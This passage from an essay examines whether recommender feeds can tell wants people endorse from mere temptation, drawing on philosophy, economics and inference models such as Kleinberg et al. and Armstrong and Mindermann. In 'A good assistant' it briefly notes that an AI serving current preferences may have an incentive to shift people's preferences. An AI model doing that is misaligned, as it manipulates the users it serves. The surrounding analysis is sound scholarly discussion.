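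Their main argument concerns Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is nearer the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory of every published fact. If his reasons show that fruit is better, SuperReasoner takes the fruit. But his reasons may not settle the choice. He may know exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, yet find no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. He then feels the same pull as Joe towards whatever is in front, and breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. In that case, removing Joe's errors would not reveal which food he really prefers.

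Infante and colleagues also mention an experiment in which students who had been given a mug wanted about $7.12 to part with it, while others who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at about $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is the mistake.

They accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as when a household pays more than it needs to for identical electricity. They also concede that a model with two conflicting systems may reasonably describe drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Their doubts are mainly about applying the same model to everyday inconsistency.

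Fumagalli replies that we can set out what it takes for a preference to be informed and consistent, and then see which of a person's preferences qualify, without supposing that an inner agent produced them. *The Econ Within or the Econ Above* defends a similar position. Fumagalli adds that conflicting evidence can still set limits on what a person might prefer. Suppose one person shows the same gap as the two groups of students. However we ask, she would rather have the mug than $2 and would rather have $10 than the mug, but at $5 her answer depends on the question.

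This reply keeps the idea of an informed preference but drops the assumption that everyone has one about everything. That seems right to me for feeds too, where many choices between two clips must be like Joe's choice between cake and fruit.

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, would rather stop looking for people's true preferences. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's 2018 book as an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that each person could agree to for their own benefit. Sugden measures that benefit by opportunity, so people gain from having more options, whatever they choose and however inconsistent they are. A video service that followed this principle would keep crash clips available, make other things easy to find and let people leave or switch off personalisation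 without trouble. It would not try to decide which of their wants were genuine.

The principle protects people from a designer who thinks he knows their real wishes. But a feed has to put something first, and counting options doesn't determine the order. If viewers, like Joe, tend to take what is in front, the order largely decides what they watch. Some people also want fewer options. Participants in the phone experiment gave up money to keep their screen-time limits. Sugden could welcome the limit as an extra option when they set it, but a button to override the limit at eleven at night would also count as an extra option.

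### Biases in reflection

People who stop to think can make mistakes they wouldn't have made otherwise. Infante and colleagues cite research by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman (1998) on the focusing illusion, in which whatever a person is thinking about seems more important than it is. Students in California and the American Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. The question had made them think about differences between the places, such as the weather, that matter little on most days. The survey question "Do you want to see fewer accidents?" similarly directs attention to accidents, and may make two clips a week seem like a bigger problem than they are.

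People also give answers that make them look good, such as five-star ratings for documentaries they don't finish. In *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (2007), Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan reviewed experiments and found that people admit to more drug use when they fill in a form themselves than when an interviewer asks. Privacy makes people more candid, but it doesn't help when they also want to look good to themselves.

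The wants people endorse on reflection tend to be for work, health and learning, so reflection may undervalue rest and play. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found in *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006) that regret about choosing pleasure over work faded with time, while regret about choosing work over pleasure grew. A person might therefore regret an evening of silly videos the next morning but be glad of it five years later.

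The later judgement is not necessarily better, since after five years people may have forgotten why the work mattered or how tired they were. But the result shows that "on reflection" is incomplete unless we say when the reflection takes place. It also gives designers a reason not to treat a single answer, such as one given on a Monday morning, as a person's true view.

### When behaviour is wiser than belief

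Philosophers who doubt that we should always follow our reflective judgment often discuss Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) recounts the main episode. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is a kind of theft, and his conscience tells him to report Jim. He sets off in a canoe to do it and meets two armed slave hunters, who ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and blames his upbringing for his weakness.

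Huck thought he had given in to an impulse. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that he was responding to something his beliefs left out. Huck had come to see Jim as a person like himself during their time together, though he had never put this into words, and that perception stopped him from turning Jim in. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes Arpaly's general claim, from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, that someone can be "more rational for acting against her better judgment".

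Clarke thinks this reading ignores the end of the novel. Jim is held prisoner in a cabin, and the boys could easily free him. Instead, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's three-week game of staging a romantic escape. Rats bite Jim, and he damages his teeth on a piece of brass the boys hid in his food, but Huck shows no concern. Clarke concludes that Huck probably never recognised Jim as a person, and that people need conscious moral thought to overcome bad assumptions. Huck had given up on such thought after the episode on the river, when he resolved to do whatever came handiest.

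Clarke makes a good case about the book, and it is a reason to be wary of sympathetic impulses in general, but it doesn't rule out the possibility Arpaly describes. Consider a 19-year-old whose family taught him that attraction to other men is shameful. He says sincerely that he feels none, yet he looks longer at pictures of men and scrolls past them more slowly. Ten years later he is happily married to a man and says he knew all along without admitting it. A system that discarded every signal he didn't endorse at 19 would have discarded the most accurate evidence it had about him.

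A better-informed version of him might have endorsed the want that his behaviour suggested, since at 19 he was missing facts about himself and had good reason to be afraid. But the system can't know what that version of him would want. In its records, he could resemble a recovering drinker who keeps looking at pictures of beer but says he doesn't want it.

In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) offer one way to separate them. They argue that an action reflects the whole person to the extent that the beliefs and desires behind it are deep and don't conflict with equally deep ones. They reject the idea that a person's real self consists of what they reflectively approve of. The theory is about praise and blame, but the same test could apply to wants. Depth alone doesn't separate the two cases, because a craving for alcohol may be as persistent as an attraction. But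 the drinker's craving threatens his health, his job and his children's trust in him, while the young man's attraction conflicts mostly with one belief about what is shameful and with his fear of his family.

We shouldn't treat the signal as worthless, but that doesn't mean a feed should act on it by showing him pictures of men. He might be curious about clothes, and somebody at home might see the screen.

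### Four cases

The person who paused on the road accident out of worry for their sister would not endorse seeing more crashes once they knew she was safe. If they had paused out of curiosity instead, they might say the next morning, calm and knowing what the clip contained, that they were glad to have watched it but would hate to see ten more. Endorsement therefore has to cover how much of something a person sees, as well as what kind of thing it is.

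Ashton and Franklin describe the guilty pleasure of enjoying a film while wishing one didn't. Whether the viewer would endorse that enjoyment on reflection depends on the reason for the wish. If she is ashamed of romantic comedies only because her friends mock them, the wish may vanish when she thinks about it in private, and she will stand by her enjoyment. If the films keep her up until two and leave her exhausted at work, the wish will probably survive. A simple test based on second-order desires would count both wishes against the films, so telling the two cases apart requires checking the reason for each wish.

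A relapsing smoker's wish to quit comes closest to a clear case of a want endorsed on reflection. She has the wish when she is calm, when she is alone and on every day of the year, and learning more about smoking only strengthens it. But informed reflection must also include the drawbacks of quitting. If she pictured the weeks of withdrawal accurately, she might prefer to cut down, or to wait until after her exams. A smoker who knew all this and chose to keep smoking would also meet the standard, even if her doctor disagreed.

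The standard does worst with views that other people have imposed. A woman whose community taught her that ambition is shameful in women might linger on videos about engineering courses but, when asked, say calmly and in private that she would rather not see them. Her view may rest partly on falsehoods that facts could correct, such as that women are bad at mathematics. Brandt also counted a desire as mistaken if a person absorbed it from their culture and would not have formed it through real experience of the thing. The woman could test her preference by taking a course.

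But she might learn all the facts, try the course, enjoy it and still think it wrong for her. Knowing that her community gave her this view need not change her mind, because everyone's values come from somewhere, including those of people who admire ambition. Shemmer requires that someone she has good reason to trust could justify the advice, but that doesn't help much either if she trusts only the people who taught her the view.

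### A good assistant

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value, have run into the same difficulty. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) regard informed preferences as a partial solution. They help when a person's preferences change through learning or better reasoning, because the later preferences are better founded, but not when preferences drift or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, because neither set is more informed than the other. If an AI system then serves whatever the person currently prefers, it may have an incentive to shift those preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

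Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow a standard for what a good assistant does. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants, and doesn't carry preferences over from one setting to another without good reason. It accepts that some options can't be ranked and leaves those choices to the person. It gives people's values priority over their immediate requests, and lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them. It refuses to help people harm others.

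They argue that developers already do something like this when they train chatbots on paid workers' choices. A worker who picks the more helpful of two answers is judging how well each meets a standard of helpfulness, and may have no personal use for either. If so, her pauses and glances are evidence about that judgement, but only weak evidence of what she wants for herself.

If the woman who lingers on engineering videos asked about courses, a good assistant would answer honestly, without promoting engineering or hiding it. This is better than following either her behaviour or her stated view. However, it relies on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable influence, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit is hard to draw. They think society will have to decide collectively what good assistance involves. Also, a feed that earns money from viewing time is not an assistant, so the standard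 would apply only if its owner accepted that role.

### A working definition

The surviving conditions give a version of the third premise that a designer could use:

A person endorses acting on a want, in a given setting and to a given extent, if they would approve of doing so when they are calm, know the main relevant facts, and have nobody to impress or fear. Their answer must also be the same on different days.

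If they would consistently disapprove under those conditions, they reject the want. If their answers vary, or they would have no view, the matter is undetermined. Joe's choice between cake and fruit is undetermined, as are the mug at $5 and probably much ordinary scrolling. Even if the young man at 19 says he rejects his attraction, he has not rejected it in this sense, because he has somebody to fear.

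Huck is a harder case for the definition. He would have endorsed helping Jim if meeting the conditions had changed his mind about slavery. But if Clarke is right about how little Huck had understood, he might have gone on condemning the best thing he did. The definition allows this because it covers whatever people stand by, including bad views.

It also leaves open which facts are the main ones, and it can give two answers when the choice itself changes the person. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they don't. A feed can produce a milder case with the opposite pattern, where the person endorses whichever outcome he gets. After a year of crash clips, a viewer might calmly say that they are interesting and that he wants to keep them, but after a year without any, he might be just as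 calm and well informed, and glad to be rid of them. A designer choosing between those years can't justify the choice by what the viewer would endorse, because he would endorse either one after living through it.

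## Why behaviour alone cannot show whether an item is valued or only tempting

A designer who wants to serve only endorsed wants still has to find out which those are, and most platforms have little evidence except records of what people watched. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the difficulty with a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them before noticing. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

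### Two selves and one feed

One model splits a person browsing a feed into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. The model treats the reflective self's wants as the person's real ones. Present bias could cause this split, but the model doesn't depend on the cause.

If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. At some point the reflective self has had enough, and further items are then worth nothing to it. Four quantities describe a session:

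- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the person could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that the person carries on regardless.

The session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them brings a net gain of v − W. The second lasts for as long as the impulsive self keeps going, which is p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs W, because the person gains nothing and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases together gives

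expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. If the expected utility is negative, the person stays away.

### The same sessions with different value

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1. The table compares a tempting feed with one that has no temptation at all:

| | q | p | Items wanted | Items not wanted | Session length | Utility |
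|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting feed | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 2 × 5 − 9 = 1 |
| Feed without temptation | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 2 × 14 = 28 |

A platform that measured average session length would rate the two feeds equally, although the second is worth 28 times as much to the person. The formula for session length doesn't include v, the value of an item, so if v in the tempting feed rose from 3 to 10, utility would rise from 1 to 36 but sessions would stay the same length.

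The platform could look at more than the average. Only 2% of sessions on the tempting feed end after one item, compared with 7% on the other, so an analyst who knew the model was correct could tell the two feeds apart.

This doesn't work for every pair of feeds, because p and q affect session length in exactly the same way. If we swap them in the tempting feed, so that q is 0.9 and p is 0.8, the person wants 10 items on average and watches 4 more. Sessions still average 14 items, and this time the distribution of session lengths is identical too, but utility is 16 instead of 1.

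### Longer sessions, then none

Now suppose a platform keeps q at 0.8 and makes its content steadily more tempting:

| p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 | 0, because the person stays away |

Until the last row, every change looks like an improvement to a platform that measures success by session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the person with a utility of exactly zero, so they would be just as well off if the app didn't exist. If the content were any more tempting, they would quit altogether.

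The platform in this model aims to make people happy, but it goes wrong because it assumes that people who watch more are happier. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting their account are often among a platform's heaviest users. That fits the model, but it is a casual observation and they offer no data on it.

### When longer sessions are good news

Tempting content can also be better content. If v rises with temptation as 3 + p, utility rises from 10 with no temptation to about 11.5 when p is 0.55. It then falls to zero when p is about 0.94 and sessions last nearly 20 items. A platform that removed everything tempting would therefore leave this person slightly worse off than one that kept some of it.

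Sessions can also get longer and worse without any temptation. Someone who wants to fix a tap may have to watch eight videos worth 2 each when five worth 3 each would have been enough. With W at 1, the longer series gives a utility of 8 and the shorter one 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximising session length can harm people only if it leads to more temptation or to longer series of less valuable items.

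Maximising engagement is therefore nearly harmless if there is little temptation and all the content is about equally valuable. Suppose that, whatever mix of content the platform picks, p is never above α and v is always within β of some typical value v<sub>0</sub>. The person then loses at most

2βL + α(v<sub>0</sub> + β)/(1 − α)

compared with the best mix, where L is the average session length with that best mix. If α is 0.05, β is 0.1, v<sub>0</sub> is 3 and L is 10, the loss is at most about 2.2 out of a utility of roughly 20. An app for looking up recipes might meet these conditions. But the platform would have to know that it met them, and session lengths don't reveal p or v.

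### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every item is drawn from the same mix and that watching items doesn't change the person, so it leaves out the habit formation that Allcott and colleagues measured in their phone experiment. It also assumes that people know roughly how much good a visit will do them. Someone who always expects to watch five items and always watches 14 might keep coming back to a feed that makes them worse off, so quitting may be a less reliable warning than it is in the model.

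Assuming that the reflective self is always right simplifies the mathematics, but the assumption fails for someone like the 19-year-old who had learned to be ashamed of his attraction to men.

The basic model covers a feed that plays one item after another. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider a page that offers several previews, any of which can tempt the impulsive self. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% on a page with four previews and 65% on a page with ten. More previews let the reflective self find something better, but also make it less likely that the reflective self will choose.

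People may also try to steer what the system learns. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who opens a music app to hear calm music while working, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Impulse determines how long they keep listening, so the singer's songs produce longer sessions. To teach the app that they want calm music, they have to rely on what they deliberately choose to play.

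Engagement can be a poor guide to what people value even when they have no inner conflict. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model people who see two recommendations and choose whichever option they value most, including neither. Suppose one person in a hundred loves a niche genre and values its items at 99, compared with 1 for popular items. Shown two popular items, she already picks one about 84% of the time, so offering her the niche genre can raise that only to 100%. A platform that counts choices therefore has little reason to find out which people love the niche genre.

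When such people are rare, the policy that maximises engagement never shows niche items. Besbes and colleagues compared it with a policy that starts with a mix of both kinds and adapts to each person's choices. For a platform that gives each interaction 99% of the weight of the one before, the mixed policy reduced engagement by 0.12% and increased utility by 53%.

### Opposite values, identical behaviour

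These models all assume something about how people make decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't determine a person's values from behaviour without such an assumption. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

They describe a person by two things. The values, R, give every option a score in every situation. The decision procedure, D, turns values into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. The behaviour is then

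B = D(R)

The observer knows B completely, that is, what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. The observer must infer R from B.

Any set of values, such as a deep hatred of crisps, can be paired with a decision procedure that doesn't depend on values and produces whatever the guest at the party does. The pair fits the guest's behaviour perfectly, so the behaviour doesn't rule out a hatred of crisps or any other values.

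The observer can also take the correct explanation and reverse both halves. Suppose the guest values crisps at 3 and salad at 1, and picks whichever scores higher. She takes the crisps. If she valued crisps at −3 and salad at −1, and picked whichever scored lower, she would also take the crisps. In general, let −D be the procedure that does with any set of values what D would do with the opposite values. Then

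−D(−R) = D(R) = B

Several very different accounts therefore fit a guest who always eats the crisps:

| Her values | Her decision procedure |
|---|---|
| Crisps are good | Picks the best option |
| Crisps are bad | Picks the worst option |
| None | Follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation |
| Doing exactly what is on that list | Picks the best option |

A system that adopted the second account and tried to help her would take away the crisps and everything else she liked.

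### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The explanation with no values needs little more than that program, so it is close to the simplest possible.

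The reversed account is about as simple as the correct one. The instruction "pick the lowest" is as short as "pick the highest", and negating every value takes very little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct account is probably longer than the account with no values. It has to specify the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This claim is a conjecture and may be wrong. The shortest program for human behaviour could contain something like values, much as the shortest description of planetary motion contains a law of gravity. The problem of reversed values would remain even then, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

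### Assumptions people share

People infer each other's wants all the time, and they often agree. Nobody who sees a party guest eating crisps thinks the guest hates them and is trying to eat the worst thing on the table. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. One is that people are usually trying to do something they consider good.

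That is enough to rule out the reversed account, so the proof does not mean we can never know what anyone wants. But the assumption helps less in deciding whether the guest enjoyed the crisps or merely couldn't stop, because both are ordinary things for a person to do. People judge such cases differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these judgments vary between cultures, and that people assess even their own values differently when the same questions are asked in a different order.

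If we knew exactly how much weight someone put on the present, we could correct for that bias. A known bias can even make choices more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so we can't infer their preference from the move. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so we can infer which one they prefer.

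Correcting for the wrong bias can be worse than not correcting at all. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after losing sleep working on it. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumed present bias might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

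### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn a person's biases instead of assuming them. They simulated people walking around small grids with rewarding and harmful squares. Some of the simulated people were rational and others had a bias, such as giving in to a smaller reward on the way to a larger one, seeing only nearby rewards, or underestimating the risk of slipping. Half of them also made random errors.

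The researchers gave the system 8,000 examples of behaviour, from which it had to infer which squares the person valued. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that each person made decisions in the same way on every grid. They added one of two other assumptions. In one version, they gave the system the person's values on 7,000 of the grids, and it had to infer them on the rest. In the other, they gave it none of the values, but it started from a model of a rational person and adjusted that model to fit the behaviour.

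The researchers scored each method by how much reward a planner would collect if it relied on the inferred values:

| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that people always choose the best action | 67% |
| Assume that people make random errors but have no bias | 80% |
| Learn the biases from grids with known values | 90% |
| Learn the biases, starting from a rational person | 86% |
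| Learn the biases without either assumption | 3% |

The system was useful only when it was given modest assumptions. Yet the useless version, which lacked them, usually predicted best what people would do when the researchers moved the walls. For a perfectly rational simulated person, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from a model of a rational person. Its errors about values and decision-making cancelled out. A platform that chose models by how well they predicted behaviour would have chosen the useless version.

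Learning biases brought gains, but the learned planners were only approximate. For a rational person who made no random errors, exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while both learning methods recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the time being, this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases. The experiment also used no real people.

Starting from a model of a rational person worked partly because most of the simulated people were close to rational. A man who keeps reinstalling a betting app is not close to rational about betting. The same starting point would favour the conclusion that he values his bets, when the system was supposed to find out whether he does.

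### Rational people are ambiguous too

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, confirms that some ambiguity remains even when people make no mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring values from a series of actions. The analyst usually has to infer a person's values, their beliefs about what each action will lead to, and how much they discount the future. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, ten numbers describe the behaviour completely, but the analyst has 211 unknowns.

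Knowing the beliefs and the discounting would not be enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a proof that many different values still fit, "regardless of how rich the data is". The analyst can pick any number Φ for each situation and add

Φ(now) − δ × expected Φ(next)

to the value of every action, where δ is the discount factor, without changing what the person would do.

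For example, let Φ be 10 when a woman is in a feed and 0 when she is away from it, with δ at 0.9. In the new account, opening the feed is worth 9 less to her than in the original, each further item is worth 1 more, and leaving is worth 10 more. The discounted changes add up to zero for every possible visit, so her choices stay the same. But the new account describes somebody who dreads opening the app and is relieved to leave it, and the original doesn't. The change wouldn't mislead a system about which visits were better overall, as a reversal of her values would, but it could mislead a system that treated a single item's score as that item's value.

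Inference can still work well with reasonable assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Drivers mostly want to reach a destination and are rarely tempted to keep driving once they arrive. The survey also describes research that inferred what professional tennis players believe about their own serves, which was possible because the researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win.

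### What could break the tie

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a feed has q at 0.8 and p at 0.9, or the reverse. After a million sessions the odds will still be even, because each session length has the same probability in both cases. Timing each item to the millisecond wouldn't help unless the analyst had reason to think people spend different amounts of time on wanted and unwanted items.

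An interruption could distinguish the two cases because it gives the reflective self a chance to leave. If the app inserted a break before a randomly chosen item, the person would leave 9 times out of 14 in the more tempting feed and 4 times out of 14 in the other. Who visits also differs. With v at 3, the more tempting feed is worth opening only for people whose time is worth less than about 1.07 per item, while the other is worth opening for anyone whose time is worth less than about 2.14. The more tempting feed therefore has fewer visitors, although session lengths are the same in both.

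Leaving at a break and staying away are also behaviour. They help distinguish value from temptation under the model's assumption that the reflective self controls them, but that assumption can fail. For example, someone who opens an app out of habit hasn't decided that the visit is worthwhile.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, and only one unlikely pair of cards can beat it. She might call his bet to win money, having worked out that he probably doesn't have those cards, or to charm him by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that he does. The call is the same either way, but an observer who knew whether she was calculating odds or studying his face could tell why she called. With real people, this requires knowing what a glance or a brain signal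 means, and researchers still disagree about that even for craving, which is well studied.

Platforms can also ask users what they want. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behavioural data can't reveal people's preferences about their own desires, and that a recommender designed to respect those preferences could hardly avoid questioning its users. Strictly speaking, an answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies, because the same answer could come from a person who always says the opposite of what they mean. To learn anything from the answer, a designer has to assume that people who are calm and have nobody to impress usually tell the truth about what they want. That assumption is sometimes false, but it is much safer than assuming that they wanted every item they watched.

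## Methods for discounting signals a person would not endorse

A designer who has decided not to take behaviour at face value still has to work out how much to discount a signal such as nine seconds spent on a crash clip. Researchers have proposed several methods, each of which supplements the viewing record with a different addition, such as ratings, a complaint button, the timing of later visits, a model of temptation, evidence that a choice went wrong, or answers to direct questions.

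### Comparing ratings with choices

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that people care more about an item's value when they rate it than when they choose it. Choosing is often impulsive, while rating makes people think about what they got from the item. If an item has a value u and a temptation t, one viewer's scores might be

choice score = 0.3u + 0.7t

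rating score = 0.8u + 0.2t

A documentary with a value of 8 and a temptation of 2 gets a choice score of 3.8 and a rating score of 6.8. An outrage clip with a value of 2 and a temptation of 9 gets 6.9 and 3.4. A feed that learned only from choices would put the clip first. A system that had both scores and knew the weights could work out the value:

u = (0.7 × rating − 0.2 × choice) / 0.5

This gives (4.76 − 0.76) / 0.5 = 8 for the documentary and (2.38 − 1.38) / 0.5 = 2 for the clip, which are the true values.

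The 0.5 at the end is the difference between value's weight in ratings and its weight in choices. A one-point error in a rating therefore changes the estimated value by 1.4 points. If value's weight in ratings were only 0.4, the difference would be 0.1 and the same error would change the estimate by 7 points.

The system also has to estimate the weights and may get them wrong. The table adds two items and shows the estimated values if the system assumes the wrong weight for value in ratings. The true weight is 0.8.

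| Item | Temptation | True value | Estimate if assumed weight is 0.5 | Estimate if 0.75 | Estimate if 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 2 | 8 | 14.3 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Thriller | 9 | 7 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Lecture | 1 | 5 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Outrage clip | 9 | 2 | −5.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

At 0.5 the system overcorrects, penalising items for being tempting, so it ranks a dull lecture above a good thriller. At 1 it assumes ratings reflect only value and ranks the thriller above the documentary. At 0.75 its estimates are slightly off, but the ranking is correct.

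Knowing an item's value doesn't settle whether to recommend it, because the person may not watch it. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. The method therefore ranks items by

expected value = P × u + (1 − P) × w

where P is the chance that the person picks the item and w is the average value of what they would do otherwise.

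Suppose our viewer would pick the documentary 27% of the time and the thriller 96% of the time, and would otherwise do something with a value of 3. The documentary has an expected value of about 4.4 and the thriller 6.8, so the system should recommend the thriller. If the viewer would otherwise revise for an exam, with a value of 9, the expected values are 8.7 and 7.1, both below 9, so the system should recommend nothing. A tempting recommendation is therefore useful when it draws people away from something worse.

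*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* makes a similar comparison for recommended activities. It defines regret as what a person lost by following the recommendation.

Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and 250 items. Their method gave users more value than ranking by value alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks. They then used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which films people chose from, so the researchers treated each rating as a choice from a list that a ratings-based recommender might have shown. They also assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings.

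From this they estimated how tempting each film was to each person, treated the estimates as true, and simulated 50 rounds of viewing. Their method again beat recommendations based on ratings or clicks. But the simulated viewers behaved exactly as the method assumes people do, so the test doesn't show whether real people behave that way. The model also suits Netflix better than a social feed, where people see most items without choosing them.

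### Trusting one button

A designer could instead pick one signal that is almost always reliable and use it to calibrate the others. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, call such a signal an anchor. For Twitter notifications, they used the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

A simplified example shows how an anchor works. Suppose people press the button only on items they don't value, and on 1% of those. If they press it on 0.35% of the notifications they click, then they didn't value 35% of those notifications. If they press it on 0.1% of the posts they linger over, the same reasoning suggests that they valued 90% of those posts.

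The real calculation has to allow for people opening a post to find out whether they want less of that kind. Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users, with and without this allowance:

| Behaviour | Chance the person valued the post, without the allowance | With the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 32% | 65% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Liked | 67% | 95% |
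| Retweeted | 72% | 96% |
| Lingered over 6 seconds | 26% | 80% |
| Lingered over 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |
| Lingered over 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |

With the allowance, lingering for more than 20 seconds is stronger evidence of value than a like, so this method did not discount dwell time at all. Someone engrossed in a crash clip is unlikely to stop and press "See less often", and the model treats not pressing it as evidence that they value the clip. The button identifies posts that people recognise as unwanted, but it will miss many that they enjoy while wishing they didn't.

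The large change in the lingering figures also shows how much the results depend on the designer's assumptions about why people press the button. Milli and colleagues preferred the second set of results because it matched what one would expect, for example that any engagement should be better evidence of value than none. They did not compare the results with users' own judgements, though they recommend doing so. They also had to assume that people valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen.

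A positive anchor wouldn't necessarily be safer. They point out that people also press "like" to bookmark a post or to end a conversation.

### Watching when people come back

Session length can be the same for a valuable feed and a tempting one, so *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier et al., 2024) uses return visits instead. It assumes that temptation brings people back soon or not at all, while the effect of a worthwhile visit lasts longer.

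They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. A visit s days ago adds

a<sub>1</sub>β<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−β<sub>1</sub>s</sup> + a<sub>2</sub>β<sub>2</sub>e<sup>−β<sub>2</sub>s</sup>

to the current rate of visits per day. Here a<sub>1</sub> is the number of extra visits that temptation eventually causes and a<sub>2</sub> the number that value causes. The β terms set how quickly each effect fades. The researchers used 4 for temptation and 1 for value in most of their experiments. With those numbers, two sessions that each lead to half an extra visit look quite different:

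| Session | a<sub>1</sub> | a<sub>2</sub> | Extra visits per day, straight afterwards | One day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tempting | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| Mostly valuable | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.15 |

The researchers proved that, if the model is right, enough data on visits and their content will separate the two effects. One condition is that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which most personalised feeds would violate.

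All the tests used simulated data. The method recovered the simulated user's tastes well when temptation faded much faster than value, but very poorly when both faded at the same rate. That experiment used about a million visits by one user, which would take somebody who opened an app ten times a day 280 years. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, but this could hide the difference between a person who is content with a feed and one who is trying to give it up.

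Habit is a more serious problem. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed that past use can affect later use for weeks. Agarwal and colleagues' model would count that effect as value, even if the person didn't value the app. An addicted gambler may feel drawn to a betting app for years. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, but they expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement for users on average.

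The opposite error is also possible. A video that shows someone how to fix a tap may be very valuable yet give them no reason to come back.

### Modelling the temptation

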